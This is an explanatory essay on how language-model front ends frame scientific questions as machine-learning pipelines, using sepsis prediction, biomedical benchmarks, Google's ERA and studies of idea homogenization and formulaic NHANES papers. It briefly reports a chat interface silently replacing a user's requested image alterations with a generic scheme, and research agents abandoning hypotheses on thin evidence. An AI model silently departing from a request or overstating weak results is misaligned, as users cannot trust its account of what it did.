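# Risks of using language models to turn scientists' research questions into machine-learning pipelines

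## What does a language-model front end decide for a scientist?

A language-model front end is software that takes a research question in ordinary language and returns a machine-learning pipeline and its results. It is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on enough text to write prose and computer code on request. After the scientist types a question, the software loads or finds the data, writes the code, runs it and reports a finding. This lets people who could not have programmed such a study run one, but it also means the software makes many of the choices that shape the finding.

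In machine learning, a program receives many recorded examples, such as patients' blood results and what later happened to each patient, and adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes. The target is the quantity the model learns to predict. The metric is the number researchers use to judge the model, such as the share of correct predictions. Because a model can memorise its examples, researchers divide the data into three sets. They fit models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and measure the chosen model once, at the end, on a test set. The pipeline is all the steps from raw data to reported result: selection, cleaning, splitting, training and evaluation.

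*REFORMS*, a reporting checklist (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), reserves the term "machine-learning-based science" for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. One of its examples is a project that tried to predict children's life outcomes to learn how predictable they are. The checklist contrasts this with a social media company that predicts clicks on advertisements. The company can easily check whether its predictions came true, and the patterns need to hold only on its own site. A scientist who says that blood tests predict a disease is making a claim about patients outside the dataset, and usually can't find out as quickly whether it is wrong.

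### Where AutoML begins, and where a front end begins

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software searches for a good model and good settings once somebody has supplied the data, the target and the metric. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes how much work comes before that search. A domain expert who knows little machine learning explains the goal to a data scientist who knows little about the subject. The data scientist turns the goal into a prediction task, checks whether the necessary data exist, cleans them, attaches an outcome to each record and builds the training and test sets. AutoML then runs its search, and the data scientist interprets the result. Even within the modelling stage, according to *AutonoML* (2020), the typical data scientist still had to select the metric and the strategy for training and validation.

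A front end starts at the beginning of that list. Most front ends are agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the output and decide their next step. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 of them and describes their central aim as letting users state a high-level objective while the agent does everything from collecting data to presenting results. In its example, a bank wants to reduce fraud, and the agent turns this goal into a task, "such as building a high-precision fraud classifier". That step already includes a decision the bank did not make, because a high-precision classifier rarely flags honest customers but may miss more fraud.

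Few developers seem to have designed for this step. By a count of the survey's table, 6 of the 45 agents cover the stage at which a goal becomes a task. That stage also includes acquiring data, so the number that help turn a goal into a task may be lower. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (Chintakunta, Nascimento and Guimaraes, 2025) found a similar imbalance in the research literature, with 3 papers on problem definition, 41 on data analysis and 33 on building and evaluating models. Both surveys predate the systems of 2026, so the proportions may have changed. An agent that wasn't designed for this step can still make the choice for the user. If it receives a vague question and has to produce working code, it has to choose a column of the data as the target in order to write the program.

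Scientists have always delegated these decisions to statisticians or to colleagues who can code, even those who know little about the subject, but they discussed the work with them. Karmaker and colleagues regard the prolonged back-and-forth between expert and data scientist as inefficient. It is, but it also gives the expert a chance to hear what the data scientist is about to do. A front end can hold the same conversation if its designers make it ask questions, but it can also give an answer without asking any.

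### One question about sepsis

Suppose a hospital researcher types: "Can routine blood tests tell us which patients will develop sepsis?" Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by infection. *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (Campagner, Agnello and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related question across several hospitals. Even for a question that sounds this specific, someone or something has to make the following decisions, roughly in this order, before any model can exist.

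| Decision | What the request settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a patient | Nothing | Everyone who arrives, admitted patients, or intensive care only; which stays to exclude |
| What counts as sepsis | Nothing | Which clinical definition, and the moment at which sepsis begins |
| When the model predicts | Only that the prediction comes before the sepsis | On arrival, every hour or on request; how far ahead |
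| Which tests go in | Partly: routine blood tests | Which tests are routine; whether age, pulse or temperature may join them |
| How to fill missing values | Nothing | An average, a normal value, a statistical estimate, or a marker for "not measured" |
| How to split the data | Nothing | At random, by patient, by date or by hospital |
| Which models to try | Nothing | One or dozens, simple or complex |
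| Which metric to use | Nothing | Ranking of patients, false alarms, hours of warning |
| What to claim | Nothing | A result about one dataset, or about patients in general |

The list applies beyond sepsis. In their checklist, Kapoor and colleagues ask authors in every field to state their population, outcome, exclusions, treatment of missing data, splits and metrics. Sepsis is a useful example because researchers have measured how results change when these decisions change. They used conventional prediction models, so their figures show how much each decision matters, but not how well a language model makes it.

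One decision is which patients to study, which affects both how common sepsis is in the data and how good a model looks. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial model on 198,494 hospital encounters, most of them emergency visits that ended without admission. By a common research definition, 2.9% involved sepsis. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) reported sepsis in 17.1% of 156,309 intensive-care stays. Dutta and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For sepsis within the next eight hours, their model reached 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.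 Emergency patients range from barely ill to dying, which makes the sick easier to identify.

The programmer also has to define the disease, because hospital records contain no field that reliably marks who had sepsis. The definition known as Sepsis-3 looks for a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score alongside suspected infection. Records don't directly show what a doctor suspected, so programmers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the researcher cares about. Here the proxy is that the doctor took blood cultures and gave antibiotics at around the same time. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and got 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under a federal rule for hospital quality reporting and 3,881 under a public-health surveillance definition. The AUROC of the same model was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 respectively.

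Specifying Sepsis-3 still leaves open whether sepsis begins when the organs deteriorate, when the doctor suspects infection, or at the earlier of the two. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tried all three readings on one public database and found between 867 and 2,178 cases. Changing the reading moved the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, while changing the algorithm moved it by 1 to 5. Part of the gap between readings came from patient selection, because the team excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and this rule removed different people under each reading. The gaps shrank when the team applied the strictest exclusions under all three readings. The decisions in the table are therefore not independent, which makes them hard to review one at a time.

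A poor choice of prediction time can leave a high-scoring model with little practical use. This choice is part of problem framing, which means turning a research question into a defined task with a population, a target, a time of prediction and a measure of success. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) points out that "will this patient develop the condition?" could mean within the next 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, at any time during this admission, or several other things. The paper compares four framings on the same hospital data. The one that scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.906, placed each prediction a fixed time before the sepsis began. The best models under the other three framings scored between 0.747 and 0.779. Yet the paper judges the highest-scoring framing to have little or no clinical value. Clinicians don't know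 in advance when sepsis will begin, so they can't know when to run the model.

The request gives real guidance only on the choice of tests, and even that guidance is limited. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes a sepsis model that uses 41 laboratory measurements, but also 7 vital signs, height, weight, age and sex. A model built on all of these might work well without telling the researcher much about blood tests. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* excluded antibiotics and other treatments from its main analysis so that the model would not rely on decisions doctors had already made. Some inputs would also cause leakage, meaning that the model receives information in training or evaluation that it would not have in real use, which inflates measured performance. For example, suspected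 infection is part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so using it as a predictor lets a model reconstruct the label. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) documents this problem.

Filling in missing values can hide useful information in hospital data, because doctors order tests when they are worried. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, the odds that a doctor ordered a common inflammation test a week after surgery were six times higher for patients who developed infections. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested a hospital early-warning model that used vital signs and age. Adding whether laboratory tests had been ordered, without their results, raised the model's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. A pipeline for the sepsis question could therefore score well partly by detecting doctors' suspicion,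 while its report attributed the performance to the blood test results.

How the data is split determines what the test set can show about a model. Cohen and colleagues kept one hospital visit per patient and set aside 15% of the data for testing, balanced by sex, age, length of stay and use of ventilation. This split shows whether a model works on similar patients from the same records. Dutta and colleagues trained on patients from 2023 and tested on patients from 2024, which shows whether a model still works a year later. Choosing an algorithm comes after these decisions, and AutoML already handled that step.

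The choice of metric can determine which trained model ranks first. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* compares two models with nearly identical AUROCs (0.950 and 0.949). The second has a higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.239 versus 0.189), a metric that penalizes false alarms more heavily when the disease is rare, but the first gives earlier warnings. Which model is better depends on whether the hospital is shorter of staff or of time, and no algorithm can determine that from the data.

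Finally, the front end decides what to claim from the results. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model in the study by Dutta and colleagues caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. Only 11.4% of the encounters it flagged were true cases. The front end could correctly report that the model predicts sepsis with an AUROC of 0.89, or that nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. Neither statement would answer the researcher's question, because this model also uses diagnoses, medication and nursing assessments.

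### Deciding, approving and not seeing

For each row of the table, the researcher can stand in one of three positions.

- **The researcher decides.** The request itself contains the choice. A scientist might ask for a prediction of Sepsis-3 within six hours, every hour, from 24 hours of intensive-care data, which is how *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* specifies its task. On these points the front end only carries out instructions.
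- **The researcher approves a proposal.** The front end suggests a definition or a time window and waits for a yes.
- **The system decides unseen.** The choice sits in the code, and the researcher reads only the result. The code may be open to inspection, but nothing draws attention to the line that matters.

Surveys tend to grade the autonomy of whole systems. Karmaker and colleagues propose seven levels, and *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a movement from manual to fully autonomous design. Grading each decision is more useful for a scientist, since one session will usually mix all three positions. Our researcher might insist on Sepsis-3, accept a suggested six-hour window, and never learn that the program replaced every missing test result with the average.

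Approval is also a limited safeguard, because it covers only what the proposal spells out. A researcher who approves the plan "we will identify sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria" leaves the software to decide how to define the moment of onset, even though the plan looks complete. In the data that Cohen and colleagues used, that choice could more than double the number of cases.

Few front ends seem to stop and ask the user. The table compiled by Rahman and colleagues, a rough guide to systems published up to 2025, records a human in the loop for 6 of the 45 agents. Only one of those six, a system for geographical data called GeoAgent, also covers the stage at which the goal becomes a task. Users of the other agents could still have asked for the plan in advance, but only if they thought to.

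## How do these systems build pipelines, and how well do the pipelines perform?

The front end's design determines how many of these decisions the scientist sees. The simplest design turns one prompt into one program. A more cautious one asks the user questions in stages and stores the answers. A third writes hundreds of programs, scores each one and builds on the best. All three have produced pipelines competitive with those of human specialists, but in those experiments people had already framed much of the problem.

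### One prompt, one program

The DREAM challenges are public contests in which teams of scientists build prediction models from shared biomedical data, and the organisers score the models on data they have held back. *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on four tasks from past challenges. Two tasks were to predict how far a pregnancy had advanced, one from gene activity in the mother's blood and the other from chemical tags on the DNA of the placenta. The other two were to predict preterm birth (before 37 weeks) and early preterm birth from the bacteria in vaginal samples.

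Each prompt specified the data, the target, the split into training and test sets, and the metric. The language model had one attempt to write the program in R and one in Python, and the researchers ran the code without fixing its errors. The researchers had already made almost all the decisions that the sepsis question raised, and left the language model to prepare the data, choose an algorithm and tune it.

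Four of the eight models produced no working program. The other four (OpenAI's o3-mini-high and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts in R and 7 of 16 in Python. The failed programs loaded packages that don't exist, couldn't fetch the data from its repository, or referred to columns that weren't in the data. Such errors usually stop a program, so even a beginner will notice them.

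The metric for the age of the pregnancy was the root-mean-square error (lower is better), a typical error in weeks that gives extra weight to large errors. The metric for preterm birth was the AUROC (higher is better).

| Task | Metric | Best language-model program | Median human team | Best human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of pregnancy, from blood | Error in weeks | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Age of pregnancy, from placenta | Error in weeks | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
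| Preterm birth | AUROC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The one win over the best human team came from GPT-4o, which used a simpler method. It wrote a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small so it can handle far more inputs than samples, and used only the roughly 350,000 DNA measurements. The human team had combined these measurements with clinical information in several stages of random forests, which average the output of many decision trees.

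The preterm-birth scores are much less impressive. An AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than chance, so matching the median team meant producing a model of almost no use. Neither preterm score supports the title of UCSF's announcement, *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth* (2026).

Both sides had advantages in this comparison. On the preterm tasks, the human teams could use extra measurements and several samples per patient. On every task except the placental one, they also received feedback from the test set, and the challenges typically let them enter the best of three to five attempts. The language models benefited from selection, because the table shows the best program for each task, chosen from up to eight after the test scores were known. A researcher who asked one model once would not have known whether the resulting program was the best one. Asking other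 models might not have helped, because the three highest-scoring models gave identical predictions on both preterm tasks.

The successful models returned their code within about two minutes, whereas the challenges had given teams three months. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* reports that the project took about three months to produce results and six to reach a submitted paper, while the original challenge teams had needed years. Part of that time was saved because the challenge organisers had already chosen the questions, collected the data and set test samples aside. Marina Sirota, a co-author of the study, told Live Science that the data started "in good shape", and the datasets had no missing values for the programs to handle.

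UCSF stresses that a master's student and a high-school student built viable models this way. This is good evidence that people with little experience can now obtain working prediction code, but weaker evidence that they could have designed the study, because the paper credits its concept and methodology to other colleagues, one of whom was first author on the report on the original blood challenge.

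The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Sarwal and colleagues report no tests of newer ones. They gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times. It again completed seven of its eight assignments, though its accuracy varied somewhat as it chose different algorithms or tuned them differently. *Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery* sets six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the broader task of building diagnostic classifiers end to end.

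Live Science also describes a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that tested language models on 293 coding tasks from 39 published biomedical papers. The models got fewer than 40% right when they devised their own workflows, and 74% right when they first wrote a step-by-step plan that a researcher reviewed before any coding began. Adding a reviewed plan seems to help a lot, but the researchers introduced planning and review together, so some of the gain may come from each.

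### Questions in stages

*From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) describes a front end built around that pause. The system, Domain-Driven Adaptable AI Pipelines (DDAP), gives the language model different instructions at each of four stages. A coordinating program stores each stage's result and feeds it into later stages.

1. Problem definition: the model asks about the researcher's field, expertise, goal, data and constraints, and adapts its questions to the answers. A doctor with brain scans gets clinical questions, and an agronomist gets questions about crops. The system stores a partly structured definition of the problem.
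2. Compute environment: the model asks where the training will run, on what hardware, and with how much storage and money. The system stores a specification that the researcher can reuse in later projects.
3. Pipeline generation: the model proposes ways to clean and transform the data, then drafts five alternative pipelines, each with its advantages and drawbacks. The system stores these specifications.
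4. Code generation: the model turns a selected pipeline into a program, which the system stores. If the program crashes, the user can send the error message back for a repair.

The researcher can read and correct the problem definition before any code exists. The researcher also chooses among the pipelines, although someone who knows no machine learning may have little basis for choosing between, say, a transformer and a recurrent network. The system makes its data-cleaning proposals all at once, without further questions.

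Ali and colleagues tested DDAP without any scientists. They took problem statements from published papers, entered them into the dialogue, ran the resulting pipelines on the same public datasets and compared the best of the five with the published model. They therefore tested the problem-definition stage, which probably matters most to a newcomer, only on questions that experts had already framed. They give Code Llama, a Meta model from 2023, as an example of the model that writes the code, so DDAP might do better with current models.

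Several results in the table below use the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

| Task | Metric | DDAP | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify crop pests in photographs | F1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Identify types of waste in photographs | F1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Assign products to known categories by title | Accuracy | 96.8% | 95% |
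| Group products by title, without categories | F1 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| Predict the direction of the Istanbul stock market | Accuracy | 79% | 68% |
| Estimate motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease from voice | Mean error | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| Estimate all symptoms of Parkinson's disease from voice | Mean error | 2.66 | 6.00 |

The two image results are respectable for a pipeline that nobody tuned. The results that appear better than published ones need more checking. DDAP's error on motor symptoms is one fifteenth of the published figure, and Ali and colleagues conclude that the system can outperform expert designs, but they don't explain how they divided the 5,875 voice recordings into training and test sets. If recordings from one patient went into both, the model could have learned to recognise the patient's voice. This is one of several ways a pipeline can produce a false accuracy figure. Reporting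 the best of five pipelines also favours lucky results.

The worst result came from grouping product titles without predefined categories, where all five pipelines did badly. Ali and colleagues suggest that the pipelines needed better ways of representing text, preprocessing suited to the task and repeated tuning. The scoring may also be at fault. A clustering program numbers its groups arbitrarily, so code that checks whether group 7 matches category 7 will mark even sensible groups as wrong. A score as close to zero as 0.001 would fit such a mismatch, but the paper doesn't discuss that possibility. Users can more easily distrust that score than an error of 0.30, which most would be pleased to accept.

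### Search against a score

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which relies on trial and error instead of dialogue. A person supplies a problem description, the data and a metric. The language model writes a Python program, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) runs and scores it. ERA adds the program to a tree, placing each program below the one it revises. It then picks a program from anywhere in the tree and gives its code and score to the model, which writes a new version. Scores typically level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

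Always revising the current leader could trap the search in a dead end. ERA therefore picks the program with the highest value of

rank + c × (1/n) × √N ÷ (1 + v)

Here, rank is the program's standing among all programs so far, and n is the number of programs in the tree. The count v starts at 1 when ERA creates a program and goes up by 1 whenever ERA adds another program anywhere below it. N is the sum of these counts over the whole tree. The constant c, which the developers set to 1, controls how much the search explores. As ERA develops one program further, that program's v grows and its second term shrinks, so ERA can switch to a program that ranks slightly below the best one but has hardly been developed.

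AutoML and ERA both search for a high score, but AutoML chooses among fixed components, while ERA can rewrite any part of the program, including the preprocessing. ERA can also use outside ideas. In some runs the researchers added a summary of a published method to the prompt, and in others they told ERA to combine two methods.

One test concerned single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity cell by cell. Measurements from different laboratories differ for technical reasons, and scientists need software that removes these differences without erasing the biological ones. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and the researchers scored them on the six datasets of a public benchmark, with about 1.7 million cells. Of 87 ERA methods, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard. The best improved on the strongest published method by 14%, partly because it combined two existing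 techniques. ERA reached this combination at attempt 429.

The COVID-19 test was retrospective. The team used data available in May 2025 to produce the weekly forecasts of US hospital admissions that ERA would have made over the 2024–25 season. Forecasts get lower, better scores when their ranges are narrow and still contain the true number. ERA averaged 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates from many expert teams. The paper's headline result, that 14 models beat the combined forecast, comes from a separate comparison that covered only three weekly rounds of forecasts.

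In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, which announces ERA's publication in *Nature*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report that the system's forecasts of hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus) rank at or near the top of the CDC's leaderboards. Forecasts submitted before the admissions happen are a much harder test than retrospective ones, because nobody can tune a program to next week's numbers. The announcement is Google's own account, but readers can check the rankings on the public leaderboards.

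ERA is also one of the few systems with results on newer models. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the revised paper repeats two tasks with five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In nine of ten comparisons, a search of 128 programs beat the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same model, although both margins for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within the usual variation between runs. On flu forecasting, ERA's error fell from 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are validation scores, so they may somewhat overstate the programs' performance, but they suggest that better language models produce better pipelines when the metric is fixed.

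ERA can't start without that metric. For the sepsis question, a person would have to select the patients, define sepsis, fix the time of prediction, split the data and choose the metric before ERA wrote any programs. ERA could then search over which inputs to use, how to handle missing values and which algorithm to use. This would save a lot of work, but if the target were unsuitable, ERA would still optimise for it just as thoroughly.

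### Do people who cannot program benefit?

There is little evidence on these questions. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Evaluation of large language model-driven AutoML in data and model management*, asked 15 people to train two models, one that classifies images and one that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Each participant did both tasks once through a chat interface and once by writing code with an AutoML library. With the chat interface, 14 participants finished the image task and all 15 finished the text task. With code, 11 finished the image task and 10 finished the text task. The image task took an average of 8.5 minutes with the chat interface and 17.3 minutes with code, while the text task took 7.2 minutes with the chat interface and 15.8 minutes with code. One business analyst failed after 18 minutes of coding, then succeeded in 6 minutes by typing a one-sentence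 request to sort product images into categories.

These differences are large for a small study, but 73% of the participants already knew Python, and only four called themselves beginners. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate the benefit for people without technical skills. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, Yao and colleagues claim that the interface eliminated syntax errors, but one of their tables lists 2.1 per session. The interface ran only on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early LLaMA models, all now several generations old.

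Participants in the study also did not have to frame a question, because both tasks came from standard benchmarks with labelled examples and an obvious measure of success. When users made less standard requests, the interface sometimes did not follow them. One participant asked for three specific alterations to the training images, but the system applied only one of them and fell back on a generic scheme. A participant who could read code might notice the substitution, but the people such interfaces are mainly meant to help probably would not.

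### Open questions without a metric

The DREAM tasks and ERA's benchmarks all had a numerical score to improve, but much research has none. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or on the web. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a prediction model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language-model use and a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

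The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They reviewed literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers had to patch one software bug by hand, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most of the collaborators had expected. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

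The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Language-model reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the run. The agents added caveats to their claims, although fixing the weaknesses required better experiments, and both had spent less than half of the $3,000 when they stopped. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

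A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of these failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Two questions are a very small sample, and both come from machine learning. The graders also had their own favoured answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. A scientist who needs a sound pipeline may need less originality than a NeurIPS paper demands, but failures such as using small, convenient datasets and drawing sweeping conclusions from a few negative tests would also damage an ordinary study. Unlike ERA, which gets a score after every change, these agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was good enough, and they did so poorly.

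### What a good score leaves untested

A result can also score well on a metric but be of little use. DDAP divided an online shop's customers into five groups and reached a silhouette score of 0.53. This score measures how compact and well separated the groups are, on a scale from −1 to 1. One group held 70% of the customers, while the two smallest together held less than 0.4%. An earlier expert analysis of the same shop reported no silhouette score, but its groups ranged from 5% to 47% of customers. Ali and colleagues note that both analyses rank customers from low to high value in a similar way. Still, a manager planning separate offers for five groups would probably find the expert version more useful, and the silhouette score does not measure that usefulness.

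An accurate forecast does not necessarily answer a scientific question. Aygün and colleagues themselves distinguish between optimising predictive models and scientific discovery, which in their view requires reasoning about theories and causes. For example, a hospital planning its beds needs only a good forecast of COVID-19 admissions, but a researcher who wants to know whether closing schools reduced admissions needs a different analysis, not a more accurate forecast.

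A hospital researcher with a new question about sepsis also lacks the comparisons these experiments relied on. No contest organiser has defined the task and held back test data, and no experts have published a score for the same patients. If the front end picks an unsuitable target or lets test data leak into training, it may still report a high AUROC, and the researcher will have no other score to compare it with.

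## Does asking the system for research questions narrow what gets studied?

The contests and benchmarks in those experiments supplied the question, but a working scientist has to choose one. A front end can influence that choice through its language model, which proposes questions when the scientist asks for ideas. It can also influence scientists who never ask, because the software makes some questions take far less work to answer than others.

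With a front end, the hospital researcher from the sepsis example could quickly build a model that predicts deaths, because hospital records show plainly which patients died. Predicting sepsis takes more work, because somebody first has to construct the label. Finding out whether a new antibiotic policy would save lives may take a trial lasting years, and automating the analysis would shorten it only slightly. If the software removes most of the work of predicting deaths but little of the work of testing the policy, a researcher under pressure to publish has more reason to choose predicting deaths.

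*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that agents' proposals will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, because language models learn mostly from mainstream, English-language academic work. Researchers who consult similar models could end up framing their questions in similar ways.

The opposing argument is that faster, less expensive analysis also helps people with unusual questions. A specialist in a rare disease who could never have hired a data scientist can now test a hunch in an afternoon. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that researchers will take more risks when they have less to lose from a failed idea. Language models may also help them with the vocabulary, code and methods of an unfamiliar field.

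Both arguments could be right, because each scientist might study a wider range of subjects than before while more scientists choose the same subjects.

### Do language models keep proposing the same ideas?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an early experiment with over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies software for human language. Some of them wrote research ideas, and reviewers rated these and a language model's ideas without knowing the source of each. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The paper also identifies the lack of diversity in the model's ideas as a problem.

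In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from people and from language models to 43 expert researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers scored the finished projects based on human ideas higher on many measures, which suggests that an idea can seem original when proposed and still lead to a poor project.

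Reviewers judge ideas one at a time, so a model can score well on novelty even when its ideas are not diverse. A scientist who receives an idea that seems new can't tell whether the same software has given it to someone else. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) tested this on a small scale. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used some information about each of 24 researchers to propose one future direction for each. Four of the 24 received an idea that overlapped with somebody else's. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often 24 colleagues would come up with the same idea unaided. The paper also warns against simply pushing the model towards more variety, because a distinctive direction is of little use to a researcher it doesn't suit.

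*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares ideas from language models with ideas from human researchers. It grounds each idea in a small set of related papers, then classifies its kind of problem, gap and contribution. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of kinds than the researchers' and leaned heavily towards combining and synthesising existing work. Such ideas can be valuable. ERA's best method for single-cell data, for example, combined two existing techniques. But a field also needs people who collect new kinds of measurements or question accepted definitions.

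The narrowness held across model families and scientific domains, so it was not limited to 2024 models. Switching to another company's model may not help much. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts designed to produce more creative answers made individual ideas more novel, but different models' answers still resembled one another. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a language model give less varied ideas than separate people do. These two papers concern general creative tasks and new products, so they are weaker evidence about science.

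This matters mainly for scientists who ask the software what to study. A doctor who brings a question from the ward has already decided what to study, though the front end may still change the question when turning it into a prediction task.

### Questions that cost almost nothing

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview, examination and laboratory data from around 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Anyone can download the results and use free software libraries to load them into a statistics program. The 2021–2023 survey has over 700 variables. A researcher can pick one as the predictor and another as the disease, run a standard regression and have the core of a paper.

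Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched a decade of literature for papers of this type and found 341 (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, 2025). The papers covered 169 predictors and 138 health conditions, which could be paired in more than 23,000 ways. Some variables were predictors in some papers and outcomes in others. For example, one paper linked C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to gum disease, and another used health behaviour to predict C-reactive protein.

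Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a statistically significant link between depression and a predictor, and only one repeated a predictor from an earlier paper. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. When researchers test many links, some will pass by luck. Suchak and colleagues therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when tests are judged together, and only 13 of the 28 results remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction assumed 28 tests and nobody knows how many other links researchers tested but didn't publish.

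In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers as redundant if they linked the same predictor to the same outcome in the same national population, with only small differences in age range or survey years. They found 411 such papers published between January 2021 and July 2025, covering 156 pairings of predictor and outcome. Six papers published within a single year linked the oxidative balance score, a score for diet and lifestyle, to chronic kidney disease.

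| NHANES papers | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-predictor papers found by Suchak and colleagues | 11 | 33 | 190 (to 9 October) |
| Redundant papers found by Maupin and colleagues | 3 | 12 | 198 |
| All NHANES papers counted by Maupin and colleagues | 1,944 | 2,535 | 5,182 |

(The 11 comes from subtracting the other years' totals.)

Redundant papers grew much faster than NHANES research as a whole, as expected from the convenience argument. Redundant papers can also mislead readers. One analysis accounted for diet quality and access to food and found that the link between low vitamin D and depression in NHANES disappeared. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that reported the link without that adjustment. Those three had 30 citations in total, compared with 2 for the more careful analysis.

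The timing alone doesn't show that language models caused the increase. The single-predictor papers tripled between 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, too late to explain much of that rise. Neither team measured who had used a language model. A short program with a text template could produce many of these papers, and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to academics, had reasons to write such programs anyway. The share of single-predictor papers with a lead author based in China also rose, from 2 of 25 up to 2020 to 292 of 316 afterwards. Suchak and colleagues suggest that publishing incentives there, or a small number of very productive groups, might explain the change. Maupin and colleagues say that their counts do not reveal the mechanism.

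A 2026 follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues), looked beyond NHANES and considered 36 health and biomedical data sources. The team fitted a forecast to each source's publication counts for 2014–2022 and checked whether the 2025 count exceeded the forecast's margin of error. Nine sources exceeded it, including UK Biobank and MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records. There were 23,005 papers on these nine sources in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Papers on the nine sources grew threefold from 2022 to 2025, while papers mentioning genomics, which the team used as a comparison, grew 1.4-fold.

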